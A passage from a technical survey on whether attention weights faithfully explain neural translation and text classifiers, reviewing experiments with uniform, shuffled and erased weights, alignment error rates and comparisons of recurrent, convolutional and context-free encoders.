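The attention model trained on shorter sentences outperformed even the model without attention trained on longer ones. Without attention, BLEU fell steeply as the test sentences got longer, while the attention model trained on sentences of up to 50 words showed no decline on sentences of 50 words or more. One long test sentence describes a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The model without attention translated the first half correctly but then wrote "en fonction de son état de santé", which means "depending on his state of health".

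Learned weights may not account for all of the attention model's gain, because the model also has an encoder that reads in both directions. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reports a gain of 5.0 BLEU over models without attention that already used dropout and other known improvements.

### Uniform weights bring the bottleneck back

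Vashishth and colleagues changed only the attention weights and kept the encoder and its vectors the same. The table shows the BLEU score of their recurrent English–German model with additive attention, and how much each alteration changed it. A version with dot-product attention had losses within 0.4 points of these.

| Dataset | Learned | Uniform, retrained | Uniform, inference only | Permuted, inference only |
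|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi30k | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |
| News Commentary | 12.6 | −8.7 | −11.8 | −12.1 |

With uniform weights, the context vector is the same at every step, so the retrained model again works from a single vector. It loses 33% of its BLEU on Multi30k, about the same as the gap between the two 2014 models (33% and 35%), and 69% on News Commentary. Multi30k's image descriptions tend to be short, so sentence length probably explains part of the difference.

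This is better evidence than the collapse on natural language inference that the model needs learned attention, because here the model keeps its whole input and loses only the ability to select different words at different steps.

Replacing the trained model's attention weights with uniform ones lowers BLEU to 1.9 on Multi30k and 0.8 on News Commentary. These scores exaggerate how much each word depends on its weights. Errors accumulate because each wrong word becomes part of the input for the next step, and BLEU rewards matching runs of up to four words. If 40% of words survived the change independently of each other, only about one in 40 four-word runs would survive.

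### Changing the weights for one word at a time

In *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*, Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2019) altered the weights for one output word and left the rest of the translation unchanged, so that errors would not accumulate. They used a German–English LSTM model with a single attention layer, which produced 139,465 tokens on the test set. Function words such as "the" and "is" made up 68% of the output and content words 32%. The table shows how many words of each class stayed the same after the weights were altered.

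| Altered weights | Function words preserved | Content words preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, with the largest weight moved | 33% | 6% |
| Uniform | 53% | 11% |
| Top position erased | 52% | 15% |
| Any of the three above | 68% | 21% |
| All weight on the top position | 71% | 83% |
| Top weight kept, the rest spread evenly | 86% | 86% |
| All weight on the last source position | 20% | 2% |
| All weights zero | 9% | 0% |

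The first three rows are counterfactual weightings, each of which would give a reader a different explanation from the original heatmap. Moradi and colleagues argue that if one of them yields the same word, the original weights cannot justify that word. The fourth row counts a word as preserved if any of the three weightings preserved it. The figures of 68% and 21% are lower bounds because nobody can try every possible set of weights. Averaging them according to how common the two classes are shows that a contradictory heatmap exists for at least 53% of all words.

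Moradi and colleagues conclude that attention cannot reliably explain a translation model's decisions, but their results for content words are more favourable to attention. Erasing the top position changed 85% of these words and keeping only the top position preserved 83%, so both were true of at least 68%. A fair test also needs to measure the effect of erasing a random position, which they don't report. Vashishth and colleagues made that comparison on their own translation models, and erasing the top position changed the output distribution substantially more than erasing a random one.

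The lower weights matter much less. Keeping the largest weight and spreading the rest evenly left 86% of words unchanged. In a heatmap from this model, the darkest cell in each row is informative for most content words, but the order of the paler cells has little effect on which word the model produces.

### Why function words survive

Function words depend more on the English already written, and content words more on the German source. After "we want", the next word is very likely "to", but the English so far doesn't determine whether the material should be "accessible" or "expensive". The content words that survived most often fit this account. "Bit" survived in 88% of cases, "course" in 87% and "states" in 73%, and all three often complete a fixed phrase, such as "of course" or "United States".

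The end-of-sentence token remained unchanged in 94% of cases. Moradi and colleagues attribute this to hidden units that track the translation's length, which earlier research had found in such models. They advise against using attention to find out why a translation stopped too early.

The decoder still depends on the source. With all weights at zero, it kept only 9% of the function words, all of them commas. Part of this loss may come from the unfamiliar input. But uniform weights preserved 53%, which suggests that a rough average of the source sentence is enough for many function words.

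The experiment also doesn't rule out that a word stays the same because the decoder received the relevant source information a few steps earlier. The decoder's state contains information from earlier context vectors, which the model computed with its learned weights.

The paper's main example is open to a similar objection. The model translates "verfügbar" as "accessible", and still writes "accessible" when "verfügbar" has no attention weight and "alle" has the most. The two words are adjacent in the source, so the vector at "alle" probably contains much of the information about "verfügbar", and the decoder may be getting it from there.

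### A score for faithfulness, and training to raise it

A follow-up paper, *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar, 2021), turned the test into a score, the share of output words that change under all three counterfactual weightings. Shuffling is repeated several times until the word changes. Ordinary LSTM models scored 76% to 78% for content words and 32% to 33% for function words, which is close to the earlier result, reported there as the share of words that did not change.

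They then fine-tuned the models to score higher. With $x$ for the source, $y$ for the correct translation, $\hat{y}$ for the word the model chooses and $\alpha'_m$ for the weights after alteration $m$, the training loss for each word is roughly

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \sum_{m} \lambda_m \log p(\hat{y} \mid x, \alpha'_m)$$

The first term is the usual training loss. The second shrinks as the altered weights make the model's own prediction less probable, so training encourages the output to change when the attention changes. The factors $\lambda_m$ were 0.5 for erasing the top position, 0.375 for uniform weights and 0.125 for shuffling.

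| | Content words changed | Function words changed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech–English, ordinary | 78% | 33% | 19.68 |
| Czech–English, fine-tuned | 89% | 82% | 20.40 |
| German–English, ordinary | 76% | 32% | 24.85 |
| German–English, fine-tuned | 89% | 86% | 25.21 |

Translation quality rose slightly, perhaps because the decoder relied less on its own previous words to predict the next one. For example, an ordinary model produced "it's all right", while the fine-tuned model correctly produced "it's all here".

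The score measures whether a model uses its attention, not whether the weights rank the source words correctly. Fine-tuning also trained the models on the alterations that the score uses. However, after training on shuffled weights alone, the share of Czech–English function words that change under uniform weights rose from 48% to 97%, so the effect isn't limited to the alteration used in training. The effect could still arise because the decoder has become sensitive to any unusual attention.

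A low score for function words is not necessarily a fault. If the model predicts "to" from "we want", an accurate explanation would point to those English words, which a heatmap over the German sentence cannot show. Fine-tuning makes the source weights matter more by changing how the model translates, so it does not explain the original model any better.

The study also tested whether sharper attention is more faithful. On German–English, a penalty on spread-out weights cut their normalised entropy from 0.29 to 0.14, where 0 means one position has all the weight and 1 means the weights are uniform. The score for content words stayed at 76% on German–English and fell from 78% to 73% on Czech–English. Sharper attention was therefore no better a guide to the output in these models, though it makes heatmaps easier to read.

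### Alignment is a different question

Researchers have often judged translation attention by comparing it with word alignment, a record of which source word corresponds to each word of the translation. The usual measure is the alignment error rate. Human annotators mark sure links $S$ and a wider set of possible links $P$, which includes the sure ones. If $A$ is the set of links that result from taking the most heavily weighted source word for each output word, then

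$$\mathrm{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap S| + |A \cap P|}{|A| + |S|}$$

An AER of 0 means that the links include every sure link and no link outside the possible ones. Alignment therefore tests plausibility. If a model relied on the wrong source word, a faithful heatmap would have a worse AER.

In *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?*, Ghader and Monz (2017) compared the attention of two recurrent German–English models with human alignments of 508 sentences. Only the first model uses the previous step's context vector when computing attention. Its alignment error rate was 0.37, against 0.60 for the second model and 0.31 for GIZA++, a standard alignment program. The first model also translated better (27.18 BLEU against 23.85), which might suggest that better alignment produces better translation.

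The results by part of speech don't support that. In the better model, an average of 68% of the weight fell on the aligned words when the model wrote a noun, compared with 49% when it wrote a verb. By a measure that covers all the weights, attention departed from alignment almost twice as much for verbs as for nouns. Yet the model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, and for verbs there was little correlation between poor alignment and poor prediction. Of the weight that missed the aligned words for verbs, 16% went to adverbs and negation, and 9% each to auxiliaries, subjects and objects. These words are relevant to the form of an English verb. A subject helps to decide between "come" and "comes", and a German auxiliary can show that the verb is in the past.

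Ghader and Monz conclude that attention departs from alignment for verbs because it captures other useful information. That is plausible, but a correlation cannot confirm it, because a low correlation would also result if the decoder predicted verbs largely from the English it had already produced and needed attention less. The 2021 scores of Moradi and colleagues give some support to this second explanation, since altering attention changed 63% to 64% of nouns but only 47% to 50% of verbs. Both explanations may be partly right. Erasing the weight on a subject or an auxiliary and checking whether the verb changes would separate them.

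### Weight on the end of the sentence

Cross-attention in transformers aligns words even less accurately. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences but Largely Explain Model Predictions*, trained a German–English transformer with six layers and four heads per layer and evaluated its alignments, again on 508 sentences with human alignments. They averaged the heads in each layer, and the best layer had an AER of 47.7%, compared with 21.0% for GIZA++. Ghader and Monz reported 31% for GIZA++, so error rates from the two papers are not directly comparable, but the transformer trails GIZA++ by much more than the better recurrent model did.

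Part of the error depends on which word the reader assigns to each row of the heatmap. At each step, the decoder receives the last word written and predicts the next. When Ferrando and Costa-jussà matched the weights to the word received instead of the word predicted, using the layer that worked best for this matching, the alignment error rate (AER) fell to 29.8%. They warn that matching the weights this way shows less about how the source influences the prediction.

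In about 61% of the remaining errors in the alignments for predicted words, the largest weight fell on the source sentence's final punctuation mark or its end-of-sentence symbol. The model had learned to give one of these two tokens a value vector of almost zero length. This was the end symbol in four of five training runs and the punctuation mark in the fifth. Only value vectors enter the average, so weight on that token adds almost nothing to the average. The layer then adds the average to the decoder's own state, so when the token gets a large weight, the state passes on nearly unchanged and the prediction depends more on the words already written.

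Attention weight on the end symbol complicates any test of whether the weights are faithful. Suppose that the end symbol has a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of zero, and the name "Burtone" has a weight of 0.2 and the value vector $v$. The attention output is $0.2v$. Erasing the end symbol without rescaling leaves the output at $0.2v$, so the heaviest weight looks meaningless. Rescaling the remaining weight to 1 changes the output to $v$, five times as large, so the end symbol looks very important. The test without rescaling measures how much content came from the symbol, while the test with rescaling also captures how much the weight on the symbol reduced the contribution of the rest of the source. A report on such a model should give both results.

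Ferrando and Costa-jussà argue that the misplaced weights therefore explain how the model balances the source against the words already written. They measured this balance by adding slight noise to each of the two separately and recording how much the probability of the next word varied. In their main example, "gentlemen" depends mostly on the preceding "ladies and", and its attention falls on the end of the source sentence. The mechanism is convincing because it follows from the nearly zero value vectors.

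The evidence that it holds across words is weaker. The paper shows the balance for one sentence and gives no correlation over the test set. It also lists how often words of each part of speech put more than half their attention weight on the closing tokens.

| Part of speech | Words with most weight on the closing tokens |
|---|---|
| Adpositions ("of", "by") | 49.1% |
| Particles | 33.9% |
| Nouns | 24.0% |
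| Verbs | 12.4% |
| Determiners ("the", "a") | 9.4% |
| Numbers | 6.8% |

Adpositions and numbers fit the theory, but determiners fit poorly. In the recurrent models of Moradi and colleagues, altering attention changed only 35% to 38% of determiners, far fewer than nouns, so determiners seem to depend more on the English context. If the closing tokens measured that dependence, determiners should use them more often than nouns, but they don't. This comparison is between different architectures, and nouns may use the closing tokens often because the model splits rare words into pieces and often predicts the later pieces from the earlier ones. Still, weight on the closing tokens is at best an approximate measure of how little a word depends on the source.

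Ignoring the closing tokens and taking the largest of the other weights reduced the alignment error rate (AER) from 47.7% to 39.3%. This makes the heatmap more plausible but discards information about how much the source mattered.

### Which attention does a translation transformer need?

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) tested which of the three kinds of attention in a translation transformer need learned weights. The researchers replaced learned self-attention with a fixed bell curve centred on the current word or a neighbour. A head centred on the current word gives it a weight of 0.40, the words beside it 0.24 each and the words two places away 0.054 each, in every sentence and every layer. For cross-attention, they moved the bell curve along the source in proportion to the position in the translation. They trained each version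 from scratch.

| Language pair | All learned | Self-attention fixed | All fixed | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, small dataset | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
| English–German, large dataset | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English–French | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |
| English–Romanian | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English–Japanese | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

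Fixing all the self-attention lowered BLEU by at most 1.2 points on any of the eight tasks tested. Fixing the cross-attention too brought the total loss to between 4.7 and 10.3 points. A model with fixed self-attention and only one cross-attention head, which was learned and in the last decoder layer, recovered much of this loss.

The moving window is a less disruptive baseline than uniform weights because it gives the decoder a different part of the source at each step. It should work best when the two languages have similar word order. The results are consistent with this, since English–French lost 12% of its BLEU and English–Japanese lost 49%, although the French model also had far more training data. The experiment did not test fixed cross-attention with learned self-attention, so a learned encoder might be able to compensate by moving information to the positions the fixed window covers.

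When You and colleagues replaced learned self-attention with a fixed version in the English–Romanian model, BLEU barely changed, from 33.0 to 32.9. When they removed self-attention altogether, it fell to 27.0. The model has to combine neighbouring words, but it gains little from learning how much weight to give each one.

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, found a similar result for the encoder alone. They fixed seven of the eight heads in each layer to patterns such as "previous word", "next word" and "everything further to the left". With 2.9 million training sentences, the English–German score was 24.63, against 25.02 with all heads learned, which was not a statistically significant difference. With only 133,000 sentences, fixed patterns raised the Vietnamese–English score from 26.15 to 29.16, presumably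 because the model no longer had to learn these patterns from so little data.

They also switched off one head at a time in the English–German model. Removing the "previous word" head lowered BLEU by 3.05, while removing the only learned head lowered it by 0.58. The "previous word" head is clearly important, but its weights are the same for every sentence, so they cannot explain why the model translated a particular sentence as it did. A large drop in BLEU after removing a head is therefore not evidence that its heatmap explains the model's translations.

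BLEU may miss some of what learned self-attention does. You et al. found that it handles agreement between a verb and a distant subject better than fixed patterns do, and Raganato et al. warn that fixed patterns may make it harder to choose the right sense of an ambiguous word.

Studies that prune heads from trained models also suggest that cross-attention is especially important in translation. You et al. cite Michel et al. and Voita et al. as showing that many heads can be removed without much loss, but add that removing certain cross-attention heads in Michel et al. lowered BLEU substantially. According to Ferrando and Costa-jussà, Voita et al. also concluded that cross-attention was the most critical type. Pruning removes everything a head contributes, so it tests the whole head rather than its attention weights specifically. Vashishth et al. instead shuffled the attention weights of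 a translation transformer, and cross-attention was again among the places where the damage was greatest.

Even cross-attention is quite repetitive between layers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Sharing Attention Weights for Fast Transformer*, trained transformers in which adjacent decoder layers share attention weights. Average BLEU over ten translation tasks was 27.31, compared with 27.37 for the ordinary models. On English–German, one set of self-attention weights for all six decoder layers and two sets of cross-attention weights were enough to match the original. The shared weights are still learned, so the result doesn't make cross-attention dispensable. But if neighbouring layers in an ordinary transformer distribute their weight in much the same way, altering one may have little effect because the others still supply the same source words. A test therefore needs to alter the cross-attention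 in several layers together before it can support the conclusion that the model doesn't use it.

### Translation by language models

A language model that translates from a prompt usually has no separate cross-attention. Its self-attention distributes weight over a single text containing the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far. The weights can therefore show how a layer divides its attention between the source and the translation so far, which cross-attention weights show only indirectly.

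*Improving Translation Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Augmenting Instructions* (2023) adds up the attention on each of these parts for a sample translation and finds that the instruction receives too little in the middle layers. Its training methods raise the attention on the instruction relative to the source, and the translations become more faithful. "Faithful" here means that a translation keeps the meaning of the source, not that attention weights reflect what the model relied on. These results don't establish that the change in attention caused the improvement. Testing that would require reducing the attention weight on the instruction in the trained model and checking whether the translations get worse.

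## Recurrent, convolutional and context-free encoders

How well attention weights agree with other measures of importance depends more on the encoder in front of the attention layer than on the task. Jain and Wallace trained their models with a bidirectional LSTM and again with a context-free encoder, which computes each position's vector from a single word. Attention agreed better with gradients with the context-free encoder on all 12 of their datasets.

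### The same tasks with two encoders

The context-free encoder multiplies each word's vector by a learned matrix and replaces the negative components of the result with zero. It passes no information between positions. The table gives the average Kendall's $\tau$ between attention weights and each of two measures of importance. A range shows the lowest and highest average among the labels.

| Dataset | Gradient, LSTM | Gradient, context-free | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
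|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.29–0.40 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
| Diabetes | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 1 | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.23 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
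| bAbI 3 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| SNLI | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Replacing the LSTM with the context-free encoder raises the correlation between attention weights and gradients by 0.37 on average. The increase ranges from 0.16 on SNLI to 0.67 on the second bAbI task. The correlation with leave-one-out scores rises by about as much.

Task type makes a much smaller difference than the encoder. With the LSTM, the average is 0.36 across the seven classification datasets and 0.26 across the five pair-sequence datasets. With the context-free encoder, the averages are 0.71 and 0.66. By this measure, attention is slightly less faithful in pair-sequence tasks, whereas Vashishth and colleagues concluded that it is more faithful there.

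The two encoders classify single texts about equally well, so the comparison is fair for those datasets. In question answering, the context-free models are much less accurate. The 0.84 on the second bAbI task therefore comes from a model that does the task poorly and that a user would probably not choose.

Jain and Wallace also trained convolutional encoders with filters one, three, five and seven words wide, which they place "somewhere between" the recurrent and context-free encoders. They published the correlations for these models on the project's website, not in the paper, which says only that carefully designed convolutional models "may enjoy similar properties" to the context-free ones.

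### Agreement that comes from the architecture

Part of the high agreement in context-free models arises because Jain and Wallace compute the gradient with the attention weights held fixed. For a linear output layer with two labels, let $s_i$ be the token score of position $i$, as in the section on tests, and $x_t$ the input word vector at position $t$. The gradients of the logit $z$ are then

$$\text{context-free:}\quad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \alpha_t \frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_t} \qquad\qquad \text{recurrent:}\quad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_t} = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha_i \frac{\partial s_i}{\partial x_t}$$

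In the context-free model, each word's gradient has that word's attention weight as a factor. A word in the recurrent model affects the token scores at many positions, so its gradient depends on the attention weights at all those positions.

Random weights would therefore correlate with the gradients in a context-free model, as they would with leave-one-out. For example, suppose that the weights and the sensitivities $\partial s_t / \partial x_t$ are independent but vary by similar ratios from word to word. In half of all pairs of words, the word with the larger weight also has the larger sensitivity, so it has the larger gradient. In the other half, the word with the larger weight has the smaller sensitivity, and it has the larger gradient half the time. Weights and gradients therefore put three quarters of the pairs in the same order, so $\tau$ is 0.5. If the weights vary more than the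 sensitivities, $\tau$ is higher.

Much of the 0.65 to 0.81 on the classification datasets may therefore come from the architecture.

The attention weight in each gradient also weakens one of Jain and Wallace's defences against the objection that irrelevant words lower $\tau$. They point out that the context-free models score much higher on the same texts, which they wouldn't expect if noise were the cause. But in a context-free model, an irrelevant word with a tiny weight automatically gets a small gradient, so its rank is less noisy. Their other defence, that gradients and leave-one-out agree well with each other in the LSTM models, does not have this problem.

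They call it "an admittedly subjective question" how strong a correlation should be for attention to count as an explanation. Statistical significance doesn't show how strong the agreement is, because it also depends on the length of the text. The correlation is significant for nearly every IMDB review but for fewer than 60% of SST sentences, although the average correlation is slightly higher on SST.

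### Why shuffling and correlation disagree about the task

Shuffling the attention weights does far more damage in pair-sequence tasks than in classification, but the correlations are no higher. These results are compatible because they depend on different properties of the model.

Shuffling the attention weights changes which positions' vectors dominate the average. This badly damages predictions if the output layer needs a particular vector, as it does when information from the second text can reach it only through attention. The damage doesn't depend on which words are at those positions. Correlation with leave-one-out measures how closely the weights match the effect of deleting the word at each position, so it depends on whether the encoder has kept each word's information at that word's position.

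The recurrent model that answers "garden" puts most of its attention weight on the full stop after that word. Shuffling the weights would usually ruin the answer. Deleting the full stop would probably change little, because the model could recover "garden" from a neighbouring hidden state, but deleting "garden" would remove the answer. The model therefore depends on its attention weights, even though they rank the importance of the input words wrongly.

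In a context-free review classifier, shuffling the attention weights can have little effect even though the weights correlate strongly with gradients. If a third of the words in a review express approval, shuffling usually moves the weights to other approving words, so the prediction stays the same. The correlation is high because each word's gradient contains its attention weight as a factor. A large effect of shuffling is therefore mostly evidence about the task and how the model's components are connected, while a low correlation is mostly evidence about the encoder.

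### How recurrence makes positions alike

A simplified recurrent encoder shows how neighbouring states come to resemble each other. Let each state keep a fraction $a$ of the previous one and add the current word:

$$h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + x_t$$

A word that came $k$ positions earlier then contributes $a^k$ times its vector. If the word vectors are unrelated and have the same length, two states $k$ positions apart have a cosine of about $a^k$, provided both are far from the start of the text. With $a = 0.9$, the cosine is about 0.90 for neighbouring states, 0.59 for states five words apart and 0.12 for states twenty words apart.

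A convolutional encoder that averages windows of five words also makes neighbours similar. Adjacent windows share four of their five words, so their cosine is 0.8, and it falls to zero at a distance of five words. In a context-free encoder, the cosine between any two different words is zero. An LSTM learns how much of its state to keep for each component and each word, and a bidirectional LSTM also carries information backwards, so the actual cosines in an LSTM vary with the task.

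In symbols, the conicity that Mohankumar and colleagues measured is

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \cos(h_i, \bar{h}), \qquad \bar{h} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} h_i$$

If an encoder represents a two-word text as the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4), their mean is (3.5, 3.5). Each vector has a cosine of 0.99 with the mean, so the conicity, the average of these cosines, is 0.99. Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the context vector (3.9, 3.1), and swapping them gives (3.1, 3.9), a shift of 1.1. If the encoder kept the words apart, at (5, 0) and (0, 5), the same swap would move the context vector from (4.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 4.5), a shift of 5.7, which is about five times as large.

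The conicity of the second pair is 0.71, which seems high for vectors at right angles. The mean of two vectors lies halfway between them and so resembles both. For $T$ unrelated vectors of equal length, conicity is $1/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.27 for a 14-word premise and 0.07 for a 179-word review. Values for texts of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable. With equally long vectors, the average cosine $r$ between two positions follows from the conicity $c$:

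$$r = \frac{T c^2 - 1}{T - 1}$$

The next table applies this formula to the ordinary LSTMs of Mohankumar and colleagues, using the average text lengths that Jain and Wallace report. The last column repeats the correlations between attention and gradients.

| Dataset | Words | Conicity | Average cosine between positions | $\tau$ with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.08–0.13 |
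| IMDB | 179 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.38–0.47 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.36–0.42 |
| Anemia | 2,188 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.42–0.43 |

The 20 Newsgroups dataset has the most similar positions and by far the lowest correlation. But there is little trend among the other four datasets, and the two columns come from different training runs, so this only weakly supports the idea that similarity lowers the agreement.

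Recurrence can also move a word's information to a neighbouring position while keeping all the positions distinct. Serrano and Smith cite research by Koehn and Knowles in which the attention of recurrent translation models was sometimes off by one word for this reason. Such a model could have low conicity, and shuffling its attention weights could greatly change its output, but the heatmap would still mark the wrong words. Low conicity or a wide spread of token scores therefore shows that the weights can matter to the output, but not that each weight applies to the word it is shown on.

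### Erasing positions until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith tested how well attention ranks the position vectors in recurrent, convolutional and context-free models. The recurrent encoder uses GRUs, a simpler relative of the LSTM. They used four datasets with five or ten labels each: Yahoo Answers questions classified by topic, and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews classified by rating. For each dataset and encoder, they trained a flat model, with one attention layer over all the words, and a hierarchical model, with a final attention layer over sentence vectors. The table shows the flat models' accuracy in percent.

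| Dataset | Labels | Words per text | Recurrent | Convolutional | No encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 10 | 104 | 75.5 | 73.1 | 72.3 |
| IMDB | 10 | 395 | 49.1 | 48.2 | 45.4 |
| Amazon | 5 | 73 | 56.6 | 54.4 | 50.2 |
| Yelp | 5 | 125 | 62.3 | 60.7 | 58.2 |

The first experiment erased one attention weight at a time. Erasing the heaviest weight nearly always changed the output distribution more than erasing a random one, and the exceptions were mostly cases where the two weights were almost equal. But the difference between the two effects was often close to zero, even when one weight exceeded the other by 0.4. For 84% to 90% of the texts, neither erasure changed the decision of the hierarchical recurrent models, although these models usually divide their attention among ten sentences or fewer.

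The main experiment erases positions cumulatively, in several orders, until the decision changes. For a linear output layer with two labels, the gradient of the logit with respect to the weight $\alpha_i$ is the token score $s_i$, so the gradient order ignores the size of the weights. The product order ranks positions by $\alpha_i s_i$, their contribution to the logit. In the invented review with "film", "superb" and "slow", the attention order erases "film" first, and the decision changes only when the second word is erased. The other two orders start with "superb", which changes the decision immediately.

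In the 16 models with an encoder, the attention order usually needed fewer erasures than a random order but often many more than the gradient order. In each of these models, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order on at least 1.6 times as many texts as it needed more. In ten of them, it needed fewer on more than half of all texts. The gradient ranking, which ignores the attention weights, therefore predicted the effect of erasing them better than the weights did.

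The flat recurrent models kept their decisions longest as positions were removed. For some combinations of model and removal order, at least half of the texts kept the same label until nearly every position had been removed, even with five or ten possible labels. Decisions changed much sooner with a convolutional encoder. Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders learn to spread the evidence from a few informative words over many positions, which a convolution reaching two words in each direction cannot do. The difference between the two encoders was much smaller in the hierarchical models. The average text has only 4 to 16 sentences, so a convolution over a sentence's neighbours covers a large part of it.

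With the context-free encoder, the fraction of positions that had to be erased fell sharply, and the attention order did about as well as the gradient order or better. Attention ranked positions efficiently only for this encoder among the three. The product order still often needed fewer erasures, since a heavily weighted word may contribute little or support another label.

Random erasure also changed decisions sooner in most of the models without an encoder, which suggests that their decisions were easier to change to begin with. Not all of the early changes are therefore evidence of faithful attention. It is better evidence that the attention order now changed decisions about as early as the gradient order, because both orders were tested on the same model and the same decisions.

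For someone who wants a more readable model, a convolutional encoder sacrifices less accuracy than removing the encoder. Compared with the recurrent encoder, the flat models lost 0.9 to 2.4 points of accuracy with a convolutional encoder and 3.2 to 6.4 points with none. But a convolutional encoder limits only how far a word's evidence can spread, and the attention order still lagged behind the gradient order in the convolutional models.

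### LSTM weights in a context-free network

Recurrent encoders may spread information so widely that their attention weights are uninformative about individual words. To test this, Wiegreffe and Pinter transferred attention weights from an LSTM to a context-free network. The table gives that network's F1 scores. The weights in the last row come from a second LSTM, trained to imitate the first one's outputs with different attention.

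| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the context-free network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary LSTM's weights beat the weights that the context-free network learned for itself on all four datasets, by 0.054 on the diabetes notes and by 0.007 to 0.017 on the others. The LSTM may do better because its weights can depend on a word's context. Unlike a context-free network, it can give "great" less weight in "a great disappointment".

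This result can be consistent with the low correlations for LSTM models because the two tests measure different things. $\tau$ depends on how every pair of words is ranked, while the transfer works if the weights are high for a few useful words and low for most of the others. The correlation also uses the LSTM's gradients, and the context-free network may use a word quite differently from the LSTM.

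The last row helps explain how two LSTMs can give the same answers with different heatmaps. On SST and IMDB, the context-free network did much worse with the imitating model's weights than with uniform weights. With those weights, its SST score was below the 0.67 of a program that always answers "positive". Yet the imitating LSTM produced nearly the original outputs with the same weights, probably because its states at uninformative words contained evidence from elsewhere in the text. The context-free network has only the words themselves, which were of little use.

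On the anemia notes, by contrast, the imitating weights were as useful as the originals (0.932 and 0.931). Different words in these long notes may provide equally good evidence. If so, the alternative heatmap is a second reasonable account of the notes and doesn't discredit the first.

### Five encoders and the effect of deleting words

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2021) compares five encoders on SST, IMDB, AG News, the anemia notes and the drug-reaction tweets. One is BERT, a transformer pretrained on large amounts of text and given the same attention layer as the others. The test deletes words from the input instead of erasing weights, so it concerns words rather than position vectors. The paper also proposes making attention more faithful by scaling it with a learned score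 for each word in the vocabulary. The table shows only the models without this scaling, with results averaged over the datasets and over additive and dot-product attention.

| Encoder | Decisions changed by deleting the top word | Words deleted, attention order | Words deleted, gradient order | Words deleted, product order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.8% | 59% | 52% | 52% |
| GRU | 6.2% | 57% | 46% | 43% |
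| LSTM | 6.2% | 56% | 44% | 44% |
| Convolutional | 9.3% | 45% | 30% | 27% |
| Context-free | 8.0% | 41% | 21% | 17% |

The last three columns give the average share of a text's words that had to be removed before the decision changed. Attention was more efficient in encoders that mix little or no context across words than in those that mix the whole text. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that attention becomes more important to a model when the vector at each position contains less context. They may be right, but the table doesn't include removal in random order for comparison, so part of the difference may arise because encoders that mix less context make decisions that are easier to change, as in Serrano and Smith's context-free models.

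Attention did worst relative to the gradient order in the context-free models, where it needed about twice as many deletions, compared with about 1.3 times as many in the LSTM models. Serrano and Smith had found the opposite, that attention caught up with the gradient order when there was no encoder. The attention formula may explain the difference, because Serrano and Smith tested only additive attention. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's averages, the attention order required deleting 44% of the words with additive attention and 60% with dot-product attention, while the gradient order required 36% and 42%. They don't report these averages by encoder, so this explanation is a guess.

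Results differ more between datasets than between encoders. The attention order required deleting 28% of the words on the anemia notes, 38% on IMDB and 88% on the tweets. Only about one tweet in eight mentions a bad reaction to a drug. Deleting words is unlikely to change a "no" for the other tweets, or for notes without diabetes. Encoders can therefore be compared by this measure only on the same dataset.

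On IMDB, the attention order needed 38% of the words to change the decision, which reflects a poor ranking as well as repetitive reviews. The integrated gradients order needed only about 15% on average over the same ten combinations of encoder and attention formula, and 5% to 8% if BERT is left out.

### When recurrent encoders come out best

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022) ranked the encoders in nearly the opposite order in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*. They combined three encoders (LSTM, convolutional and context-free) with three attention formulas: additive, dot-product and "deep", which computes the score with several layers. The LSTM with additive attention did best of the nine combinations.

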